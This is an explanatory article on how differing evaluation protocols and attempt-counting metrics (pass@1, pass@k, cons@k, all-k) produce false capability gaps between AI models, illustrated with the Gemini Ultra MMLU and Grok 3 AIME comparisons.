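# How mismatched metrics create false capability gaps between AI models

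## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a way of scoring a model's answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run their models on many benchmarks and publish the results, usually as percentages. Customers, investors and governments compare these results to judge which model is more capable and how fast the field is progressing.

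Benchmarks have shaped AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped dry up interest and funding, and how a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the deep learning revolution.

Two percentages are comparable only if the same procedure produced both, and often it didn't. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle-like games whose rules the player must work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with one piece of software connecting it to the games and 99.9% with another. The first carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the second also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from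 one request to the next. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph. A rival model that scored 80% with the first piece of software would look about 20 points weaker than Astra if compared with the 99.9% score, but about 17 points stronger if compared with the 62.7% score.

### From one question to a percentage

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, is among the simplest benchmarks. A question might ask for the product of a chemical reaction.

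The evaluator first chooses the task set, the questions that count toward the score, which can omit part of a benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, notes that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble.

The prompt is the full text that the model receives. Every evaluator uses the same chemistry question, but the text around it varies. Epoch AI found four different prompt templates in four public software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, two of which include an instruction to think step by step. Some evaluators also add few-shot examples, which are a few solved questions that show the model what an answer should look like.

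The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling settings determine how the software picks one. One of these settings, temperature, controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The four libraries have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0.

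An output limit caps the length of a model's response. If the model hasn't reached its answer by then, the software cuts it off and the question usually counts as wrong. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only this limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. An eight-token limit is unrealistic for a mathematics test, but the comparison shows that the limit can change a score even when the model stays the same.

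The model may answer the chemistry question with several paragraphs about reaction mechanisms, so an extractor has to find the chosen letter in them. For GPQA-Diamond, the extractor is typically a pattern-matching rule. If the response ends with "so the third option is right" and the rule matches only "Answer: C", a correct answer scores zero. After extraction, the software compares the letter with the answer key and records a one or a zero. Other benchmarks need more complex scoring. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against a suite of tests, and some benchmarks use a second language model to judge the response.

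The evaluator averages the ones and zeros to get the published figure, so 152 right answers out of 198 become 77%. If the model tries each question several times, the evaluator also has to choose how to combine the attempts. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) summarizes the process as selecting questions, scoring each one and aggregating the scores. That summary is fair, though much of the trouble arises in the scoring step.

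Everything in this chain except the model is the measurement protocol. The 77% belongs to the model and the protocol jointly.

### False gaps

A false gap is a reported difference between models that disappears or reverses when both are tested under the same protocol. The conditions for one are common, because published scores for the same model disagree with each other. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, lists conflicting scores that were available for its comparison table. On the competition mathematics benchmark AIME 25, three companies reported 92.92, 90.36 and 89.48 for the same version of Qwen3.5-122B. On a benchmark named Multi-challenge, GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.29 according to the chip maker NVIDIA and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. The AIME spread could easily be chance, since the test has only 30 questions, but chance is a less likely explanation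 for the 13-point difference on Multi-challenge. A developer who measured a new model NVIDIA's way and took the rival's score from the leaderboard could report a lead of most of those 13 points without having a better model. *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes an older and slightly larger difference of 14.9 points between two published scores for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) were identical.

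Copying scores is normal practice. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Twenty-two reports took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the compared models under one setup. Sometimes developers have to copy scores because they cannot run the rival model. The 22 reports do not necessarily contain false gaps, but their readers often have no way to rule them out.

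Two other problems with benchmarks are often discussed alongside this one. The first is contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies in a model's training data. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that scores can fail to be comparable even without it. The second is that a benchmark can measure the wrong thing, for instance when most of its questions are easy and the user cares about hard ones. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) analyses this mismatch. Using identical protocols does not fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

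### Three parts of a reported difference

An estimand is the exact quantity that a reported score is supposed to estimate. "Capability at science" is too vague to be an estimand, but "the chance that this model, with this prompt, temperature and output limit, gets a GPQA-Diamond question right in one attempt" comes close. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applies the idea to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. Each row of an agent leaderboard describes a model together with its surrounding software, tools, prompt, stopping rule, grader and budget. A claim about the model alone needs more evidence, such as results from several models each run with several kinds of software.

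With estimands in hand, one can take a reported difference apart. Let S(A, P) be the score that model A would average over endless repetitions under protocol P. One developer reports model A under protocol P, and another reports model B under protocol Q. Then:

reported difference = [S(A, Q) − S(B, Q)] + [S(A, P) − S(A, Q)] + sampling noise

The first bracket is the capability difference, with both models tested under protocol Q. The second is the protocol difference, which is how much A gains or loses by being tested under its own protocol instead of Q. In the ARC-AGI-3 example, with noise left out, Astra's apparent lead of 19.9 points over the imaginary rival is the sum of a capability difference of −17.3 and a protocol difference of +37.2. A reader who sees only the two scores, 99.9% and 80%, cannot calculate either difference.

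The split could just as well move the rival to Astra's protocol. The capability difference might then change, because the better software might help the rival more or less than it helped Astra. So any capability difference holds only under a stated protocol.

This is also why nobody can clean up a mismatched comparison by working out what a protocol is worth and subtracting it. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, put the point formally. They ran five models on 107 medical tasks with five different scaffolds, a scaffold being the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. They then wrote each average score as a sum:

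score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

The interaction is whatever a particular pairing of model and scaffold adds or loses beyond the two separate effects. Subtracting a constant removes the scaffold effect but not the interaction. In their data, the scaffold effect and the interaction together made up about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. The size of the interaction can't be determined from that figure alone, but they also found that no scaffold was best for every model, which could not happen if each scaffold only added a constant to every model's score.

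Verma compared two ways of getting an answer from a model on MMLU. One let the model write a response and extracted the letter, and the other read the probabilities of the answer letters directly after a chat-style prompt. Switching methods changed Qwen3-14B's score by 56.0 points, Llama-3.1-8B's by 12.6 and Mistral-7B's by 1.6. The Qwen result is closer to a malfunction than to a difference of convention, because the software looked for the letter at a position where the model did not reliably put it. Even excluding Qwen, a correction calibrated on Llama would be badly wrong for Mistral.

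A change of software can affect scores unevenly even within a single model. Changing the software on ARC-AGI-3 raised Astra's score by 35.9 points at its highest reasoning-effort setting and by 80.5 points at the low setting. Part of the reason is that every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the second piece of software, so the runs that had started lowest had the most room to rise.

### Noise, and what error bars leave out

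The rest of a reported difference is chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides this into data noise (another 198 equally good questions would have given a somewhat different score) and prediction noise (the same model can answer the same question differently on a second try).

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the quantity it estimates. For questions marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 77% on 198 questions, that is √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or about 3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores from independent runs is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. At the conventional 95% confidence level, the scores have to differ by roughly 8 points before chance becomes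 an unlikely explanation.

Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much. A six-point lead on this benchmark, from one run per model, is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is more capable.

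Evaluators can detect smaller differences between two models by comparing their results question by question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this comparison cancels out the shared difficulty. Wang calculates the effect for two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If evaluators compare only the averages, they need a difference of about 11 points to tell the models apart. Pairing the questions lowers that to 8, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. But pairing requires both models' results on each question, which a percentage copied from someone else's report does not include.

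The amount of noise in a score also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Close rankings often fail this kind of check. Huang found that in 39 of the 45 possible pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, the lead was either within the margin of error or smaller than two points.

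An error bar accounts only for chance, so a small one doesn't protect against a mismatched definition. Verma's score of 0.08%, or one right answer out of 1,319, has a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points by Miller's formula, but it measures only how often Qwen3-8B can solve a mathematics problem in eight tokens.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows why a longer test does not help. In simplified form, the variance of a score is

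(variance between questions)/N + (variance between prompts)/V + further terms for judges and other choices

where N is the number of questions and V the number of prompt wordings that the evaluator tried. Doubling N halves the first term. With a single wording, V is 1 and the second term stays at full size however many questions there are. An ordinary error bar contains only the first kind of term, so it shrinks towards zero around a value that may be off. In Messing's simulations, nominal 95% intervals captured the true value less and less often as the number of questions grew.

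### Why this matters for safety

Benchmark scores inform decisions about whether to release a model, whether it has crossed a risk threshold, and what governments should require. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, but the protocol cuts its responses short or gives it poor tools. The model looks less dangerous than it is, and the developer may release it with too few safeguards. If an older model was tested under a more generous protocol, the new one may even appear safer. A false gap that makes the new model look more dangerous than the old one could lead the developer to hold it back when it poses no new risk. A false gap could also persuade a government that a foreign rival is further behind than it is.

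Cybersecurity benchmarks are not always specified well enough to ensure that different teams run them the same way. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits such benchmarks by comparing ten models' scores from each benchmark's original pipeline with their scores from a standardized one. To reconstruct the original pipelines, the auditors had to distinguish what the documentation describes from what the released code does, and decide for themselves wherever the two conflicted or left something out. Another team could reasonably have decided differently and published its scores under the same benchmark name.

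## How the number of attempts changes a score

A model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so an evaluator who lets it try each question ten times has to decide what counts as success. The evaluator might require at least one right answer, require all ten to be right, or have the model submit a single answer chosen from the ten. Each rule measures something different, and the same responses can produce scores that differ by tens of points.

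### Five ways to count attempts

Suppose that a model has a fixed chance p of solving a particular task in one attempt, and that its attempts are independent. These are the common metrics:

| Metric | The model succeeds on a task if | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | its single attempt is right | p |
| pass@k | at least one of k attempts is right | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ |
| all-k success | all k attempts are right | pᵏ |
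| cons@k | the most common answer among k attempts is right | depends on p and on the wrong answers |
| best-of-k | the attempt that a selector picks out of k is right | depends on p and on the selector |

The benchmark score is the average of the last column over all tasks. Many papers write all-k success as pass^k, which differs from pass@k by one character. For a task with p = 0.5 and k = 10, pass@k is 99.9% and pass^k is 0.1%.

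The k in these names is often smaller than the number of attempts that the evaluator ran. *MathArena* (2025), a leaderboard for recent mathematics competitions, gives each model four attempts per problem. Vals AI, which also tests models independently, ran each model eight times on two years of the AIME competition and averaged the results. Both report pass@1, because each attempt counts separately and a correct one doesn't cancel a failed one. Extra runs make a pass@1 score less noisy but don't change it on average. *PythonSaga* (2024) points out that the number of runs varies a lot in practice. The developers of the coding model StarCoder, for example, used 200 samples per problem for open models and only 20 for models that they reached through a paid interface. This difference affects only how noisy the scores are. It is a bigger problem when a table lists only "64 samples", because readers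 can't tell whether the developer averaged them or took a vote.

A best-of-k score depends heavily on how good the selector is, meaning the method for choosing which attempt to submit. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's coding model Codex and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each. The researchers then had it write 100 programs per problem. Submitting the program whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average raised the score to 44.5%, while using the benchmark's own tests to find a program that worked raised it to 77.5%.

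That last figure is pass@100. The same tests chose and graded the program, so pass@k is equivalent to best-of-k with a perfect selector. The 33 points between 44.5% and 77.5% come entirely from how the program was selected. Chen and colleagues found that choosing by the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, instead of the average, can be slightly worse than choosing at random. Every additional token lowers the sum, so this rule favours short programs.

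### Estimating pass@k

Running five attempts per task and checking whether any worked gives a noisy measure of pass@5, because a single lucky attempt moves the task's result from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs per problem, counted the correct ones, and used that count to calculate pass@k for k up to 100.

The calculation works like this. An evaluator has n attempts at a task, of which c are right. Imagine drawing k of the n at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only wrong attempts. The share of draws with at least one right attempt is therefore

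pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all tasks.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions. The k attempts in any draw are independent, so the chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging over every possible draw reduces the noise without changing the expected value. For k = 1, the formula simplifies to c/n, the share of attempts that are right. The full formula is still the standard, and *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, uses it unchanged.

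With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 draws, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only wrong attempts. The estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating p from the observed success rate and putting it into the formula from the table gives a biased estimate of pass@5. This method in effect draws the five attempts with replacement, so the same failure can count several times. The bias is easy to miss because three successes in ten attempts give 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, which is the true pass@5 if p is 0.3. But ten attempts won't always produce exactly three successes. One success gives 0.410 and five give 0.969, so two fewer successes lower the estimate much more than two extra successes raise it. When p is 0.3, this method averages 0.760 over many batches of ten attempts, while the Codex estimator averages 0.832. Two teams using different estimators could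 therefore analyse identical responses, both call the result pass@5, and publish scores several points apart.

The shortcut for all-k success, by contrast, is biased upward. The same counting argument gives the unbiased estimate C(c, k)/C(n, k). For eight right attempts out of ten and k = 5, this is 56/252, or 22%, whereas the shortcut 0.8⁵ gives 33%.

The best sampling temperature also depends on k. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and best on pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work but hurts when each is judged alone. So a developer who calculates both metrics from one batch generated at a high temperature will report a lower pass@1 than the model could have achieved. A rival model tested at 0.2 would then have an unearned advantage, even though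 both scores are called pass@1.

A reader can't convert a published pass@1 alone into pass@k to make two mismatched scores comparable, because the result depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. Chen and colleagues show three example problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt, for an average pass@1 of 36%. If all three problems had this average chance, pass@10 would be 99%. Calculating pass@10 for each problem and then averaging gives 63%, because ten attempts at the hardest problem still fail about 95% of the time.

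### How the ranking of two models can reverse

An extreme case shows the effect of this spread more clearly. Suppose Model A has a 40% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, while Model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others.

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 40% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 99.4% | 50% |
| all-10 success | about 0.01% | 50% |
| cons@64 | anywhere from about 5% to nearly 100% | 50% |

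B is ahead by 10 points on pass@1, behind by 49 on pass@10, and ahead by 50 on all-10 success. Two attempts are enough to flip the ranking, since A reaches 64% on pass@2. B's score stays the same because its successes don't depend on luck. A is the better choice for someone who can easily check each answer and try again, and B is better for someone who has to rely on the first answer. If one developer reported A's pass@10 and another reported B's pass@1, readers would see a 49-point lead for A and couldn't tell that A is less reliable.

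A's cons@64 can be almost any value, because it depends on how A's wrong answers are distributed. Suppose A makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, such as dropping the same minus sign, so that 60% of its attempts at each task give the same wrong answer. The right answer gets only 40% of the votes on average and wins about 5% of the time, and more attempts would lower that rate. If A's errors are instead scattered over ten different wrong answers, each with a 6% share, the right answer wins almost every time, even though A is still right on 40% of its attempts.

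As the number of attempts grows, cons@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model's most common answer is right. Voting therefore removes random errors but makes systematic ones permanent. Its effect also depends on the benchmark's format. On a four-option test, each question has only three wrong answers, so errors can easily concentrate on one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random errors tend to scatter. Simple voting hardly works for tasks such as writing a program, because two correct programs are rarely identical.

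Real models are less extreme than A and B, but their published rankings can also reverse as the number of attempts changes. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) collects HumanEval results for dozens of models. OpenAI's code-davinci-001 led Meta's Code Llama 13B on pass@1, by 39% to 36.0%, but trailed it on pass@10, by 60.6% to 69.4%, and on pass@100, by 84.1% to 89.8%. Its successor, code-davinci-002, also led the Python version of Code Llama 13B on pass@1 (47.0% to 43.3%) and trailed it on pass@10 and pass@100. These numbers are weak evidence about these particular models, because they come from different teams, who may have used different temperatures, and a three-point lead on 164 problems means little. But they show that a reader in 2023 could have ranked either company first, depending on the number of attempts.

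### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

In 2023 Google announced that its new model Gemini Ultra was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. According to the launch report, *Gemini* (2023), the model scored 90.04%, compared with an estimated 89.8% for the experts and 86.4% for the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.

The 90.04% came from a procedure that Google had devised, called uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. For each question it works as follows:

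1. The model answers the question 32 times, reasoning step by step each time.
2. The evaluation software counts how often each answer comes up.
3. If the most common answer has a large enough share of the votes, the software submits it.
4. If not, the software ignores the vote and submits the answer that the model gives with greedy decoding and no step-by-step reasoning.

Google used a validation set to choose the threshold in step 3 separately for each model. The procedure combines cons@32 with a single greedy answer. According to *Gemini*, step 4 is there because voting may do worse than the greedy answer on questions where the model is clearly inconsistent.

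The report also gives results for simpler protocols, some of them only in an appendix. "Five-shot" means that the prompt contains five solved questions.

| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| Single greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| Plain vote over 32 attempts | 85.0% | 87.3% | −2.3 |
| Routed vote over 32 attempts | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 |

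Ultra leads under one of the four protocols. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so gaps of two or three points are unlikely to be due to chance, but the two greedy scores are effectively tied.

Google also ran GPT-4 through the routed procedure, so Ultra's lead of 2.75 points is a like-for-like comparison. The false gap appears when a reader compares the two figures given together in the report's text, 90.04% for Ultra and 86.4% for GPT-4, for an apparent lead of 3.64 points. If five-shot is the common protocol, this lead is the sum of a capability difference of −2.7 points and a protocol difference of +6.34 points.

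The same changes in protocol again affected the two models very differently. Plain voting added 1.0 point to Ultra's greedy score and 3.1 to GPT-4's. Routing then added another 5 points for Ultra and nothing for GPT-4. The difference was large enough to determine which model ranked first. Google's explanation covers why routing can help, but not why it helped only Ultra.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on his blog, thezvi, that Ultra's five-shot score was lower than GPT-4's, and he was sarcastic about a result that landed just above the human level. He added that GPT-4 could apparently reach 89% with more creative prompting. If so, most of Ultra's lead would disappear once GPT-4 was tested with a procedure that suited it equally well. An evaluator who tries several protocols and headlines the one that most favors their own model will tend to exaggerate its lead, even if they test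 the rival with exactly the same protocol.

The report's results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, received less attention and are harder to defend. Ultra scored 94.4% by majority vote over 32 attempts. GPT-4's 92.0% is labelled "SFT & 5-shot CoT", which means the model was trained further on examples, then answered step by step with five solved problems in the prompt. Claude 2 scored 88.0% with no solved problems in the prompt. The report calls GPT-4's 92% the previous best "with the same prompting technique", but its own table lists different techniques for the two models. The table gives no majority-vote score for GPT-4, so readers cannot calculate from it how much of Ultra's 2.4-point lead came from the vote.

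### Grok 3 and o3-mini-high on AIME 2025

A similar comparison led to a public argument in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems had come out a week earlier, using the company's "highest level of test-time compute", labelled cons@64. The announcement's text gives several other scores, including 84.6% on the science benchmark GPQA, without saying how many attempts were used.

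The rival was o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini at its high effort setting. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* sets out the figures:

| Model | cons@64 | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90.8% | 82% |
| o3-mini-high | not given | 86.6% |

The 86.6% comes from MathArena and is the average over the two halves of the exam. Both Grok models score above it with a vote over 64 attempts but below it on pass@1.

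An OpenAI employee objected on X that xAI had compared its own cons@64 scores with a pass@1 score. LatestLY reports a complaint that xAI's chart had no cons@64 score for o3-mini-high. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the accusation "Completely Wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used".

He had a point, since OpenAI had also put the two metrics next to each other when it launched o3-mini. But as Data Phoenix explains, OpenAI's comparison showed o3-mini-high with one attempt beating the older o1 with a vote over 64 attempts. Voting usually raises scores on this kind of test, so the mismatch put the model OpenAI was promoting at a disadvantage, and the result still supported the conclusion that o3-mini-high was better at these problems. A comparison between different metrics can still support a claim if the difference makes the claim harder to establish. In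 xAI's comparison, the mismatch favoured the model xAI was promoting.

Grok 3 trailed by 9.3 points on pass@1, but using cons@64 added 16.0 points to its score, which produced an apparent lead of 6.7. Grok 3 mini trailed by 4.6 points and gained 8.8, for an apparent lead of 4.2. Voting raised the larger model's score by nearly twice as much, so no single adjustment for cons@64 would have corrected both scores. It also put Grok 3 ahead of Grok 3 mini, which has the higher pass@1 score.

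o3-mini-high's corrected lead of 9.3 points amounts to fewer than three right answers on AIME's 30 questions. The standard error of one run scoring around 80% on such a test is about 7 points, so even this gap could easily be chance. Neither xAI's chart nor the pass@1 figures are a good basis for saying with any confidence which model was better at math. However, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, GPQA and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

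Some participants in the argument said that even with matched metrics, a comparison would be unfair without matched computing budgets. This is reasonable because a vote over 64 attempts takes roughly 64 times as much compute as one attempt, and one model can use far more compute per attempt than another. Still, pass@1 scores for all three models were available at the time, and using them would have removed the largest known mismatch.

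### Arguments about pass@k

Pass@k attracts the most criticism of these metrics. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls it "exponentially forgiving" in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. If success means rolling one particular number on a 20-sided die, pass@100 is 99.4%, although each roll succeeds only 5% of the time. Brooker argues that a person who tries an AI agent ten times and sees it work once will conclude that the agent is junk. Agents also tend to do tasks in which many steps all have to work, and he thinks all-k success usually describes this situation better.

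All-k success can also separate models that look identical on other metrics. The best score in Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* is 99.0%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. At that level, pass@k can rise by at most one point. But a model with a 99% chance of solving each question has an all-64 success of only 53%, while a model that always solves the same 99% of the questions still scores 99%.

Guessing also inflates pass@k. A program that picks at random among four options has a pass@10 of 94%, so the metric is nearly worthless on multiple-choice benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond and MMLU. It is more useful where lucky guesses are rare. Sixty-four random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one only about 6% of the time, and random text almost never forms a working program.

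In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue on statistical grounds that pass@k produces unstable rankings, especially when k is close to the number of attempts n. Under the Codex estimator, with ten attempts at a question, a single success raises the pass@10 estimate from 0 to 1 but the pass@1 estimate only from 0 to 0.1. A few lucky attempts can therefore change a ranking by pass@10.

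Hariri and colleagues' Bayesian alternative starts by treating every possible success rate on a question as equally likely. After c successes in N attempts, the best estimate of the rate becomes (c + 1)/(N + 2), so three successes in ten give 33% instead of 30%. The model's score is the average of these estimates over the questions. This always produces the same ranking as plain pass@1, because it shifts and shrinks every model's average in the same way. The Bayesian method also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability. They advise against declaring a winner if two models' intervals overlap. The intervals remain sensible in small samples. If a model fails every attempt, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain, but the Bayesian interval still has some width.

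The researchers tested the idea by running models 80 times on every question of four mathematics competitions. For 11 models, they measured how many runs it took before the ranking matched the final 80-run ranking and stopped changing. On HMMT 2025, the Bayesian and pass@1 rankings each needed 44.2 runs on average, while the best version of pass@k needed 69.5. On BrUMO 2025, the averages were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, no method produced a ranking that settled reliably within 80 runs.

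This result is weaker evidence against pass@k than it looks, because the final ranking used as the standard of truth was itself based on average accuracy over the 80 runs. Pass@k estimates something else, and if two models resemble A and B above, a pass@k ranking *should* disagree with an average-accuracy ranking however many runs there are. Hariri and colleagues show convincingly that pass@k is an inefficient way to find which model has the higher pass@1, but their experiment does not settle whether pass@k is worth knowing for its own sake.

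Their simulations also suggest that comparing closely matched models takes many runs. For two imaginary models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions, 80 runs ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time, and it took about 200 runs to reach 95%. Even with that many runs, the intervals cover only what NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

The best argument for pass@k is that some people get many tries. Chen and colleagues chose it partly because programmers work by trying something, running the tests and fixing what fails. The researchers approximate this process by generating many programs and keeping one that passes. Brooker accepts the metric in similar cases, where tasks are simple, an automatic check is reliable and no human has to look at the failures. An attacker who wants one harmful answer from a chatbot may also be able to ask hundreds of times. For all of these users, pass@1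 understates what they can get from the model. But pass@k is the right figure only if they can recognise a success. A programmer whose tests miss half the bugs will succeed less often than pass@k implies, as Codex-S did when it had to choose its own best program.

Pass@k also helps show whether a model can solve a task at all. On the hardest of the three example problems from Codex, each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, so a single attempt would almost always fail. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 39%. Whether a model succeeds rarely or never matters when a task is dangerous, or when developers may soon be able to train the model to succeed reliably.

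The number of attempts evaluators can run limits what they can conclude from a model's failures. If a model fails a task 200 times in a row, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who made a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

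## Prompts, worked examples and output limits

A model can fail a task it is able to solve because it misunderstands what the evaluator wants or reaches the output limit before giving an answer. How often this happens depends on the prompt and the limit, and some models are affected far more than others. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when every model gets the same prompt and limit.

### Output limits

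Verma's test of Qwen3-8B with an eight-token limit was one end of a sweep over seven limits on GSM8K, all with greedy decoding. Verma also recorded the truncation rate, the share of responses cut off at the limit.

| Output limit (tokens) | Score | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
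| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The truncation rate sets an upper bound on how much a higher output limit could raise the score. Under greedy decoding, a response that ends before the limit should come out the same with a higher one, so only truncated responses can change. Raising the limit could add at most 0.2 points at 1,024 tokens and 59.2 points at 256 tokens, where the actual gain was about 42. That gain was below the maximum partly because some truncated responses had already been counted as right. Only 40.8% of responses finished within 256 tokens, yet 51.55% counted as right, so the extractor must have found the correct answer in many truncated responses.

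A generous output limit adds few tokens on average, because most responses end on their own. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average response grew from 290 to 293 tokens. Seven of the 1,319 final answers changed, none of them from wrong to right.

Models differ in how many output tokens they need. Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. In a separate run with this mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used up all the tokens and the model scored 8.4%, compared with 51.55% in the ordinary mode. Someone comparing the two modes at that limit would conclude that reasoning makes the model much worse at mathematics.

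Newer reasoning models need far higher output limits. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, and that some companies hosting the model allow fewer. Others cut responses off below the limit they advertise, so an evaluator can request enough tokens and still get truncated answers.

A high truncation rate doesn't prove that the model would have succeeded with a higher token limit. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that responses close to a 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, but long responses were also wrong more often than short ones even when they finished. Models probably write more on problems they find hard, and would have failed some of the truncated ones anyway.

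### Prompt wording

The four GPQA-Diamond libraries that Epoch AI compared differ in the text around the question and in the system message. A system message is a separate text placed before the question that sets the model's general behaviour.

| Library | Instructions around the question | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Asks for the correct answer, then adds "Let's think step by step" | None | 0 |
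| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line with the answer in a fixed form | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Puts the question first, then asks for one of the four letters | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | Asks for a last line in a fixed form, but not for step-by-step thinking | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Asking a model to think step by step can help if it would otherwise answer at once, while asking for a fixed answer format mainly helps the software that extracts the answer. Neither should matter much for a model that always reasons first and reliably states its answer. Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss fits this, since chance could explain the whole range of scores, from 74% to 80%. The benchmark is small, however, so the test could have missed a real effect of a few points. Epoch AI also reports that developers'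 own GPQA-Diamond scores match those from independent runs, which would be unlikely if the choice of prompt template mattered a lot. It concludes that prompts typically have little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like this one.

Small models can still be very sensitive to prompt layout. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested models of one to eight billion parameters with several versions of each prompt. One version moved the instruction away from the text to be classified. This lowered the scores of all five of their main models by 6 to 47 points on two benchmarks with short inputs, AG News (sorting news items by topic) and SST-2 (judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive). On two reasoning benchmarks, it changed scores by about 6 points at most.

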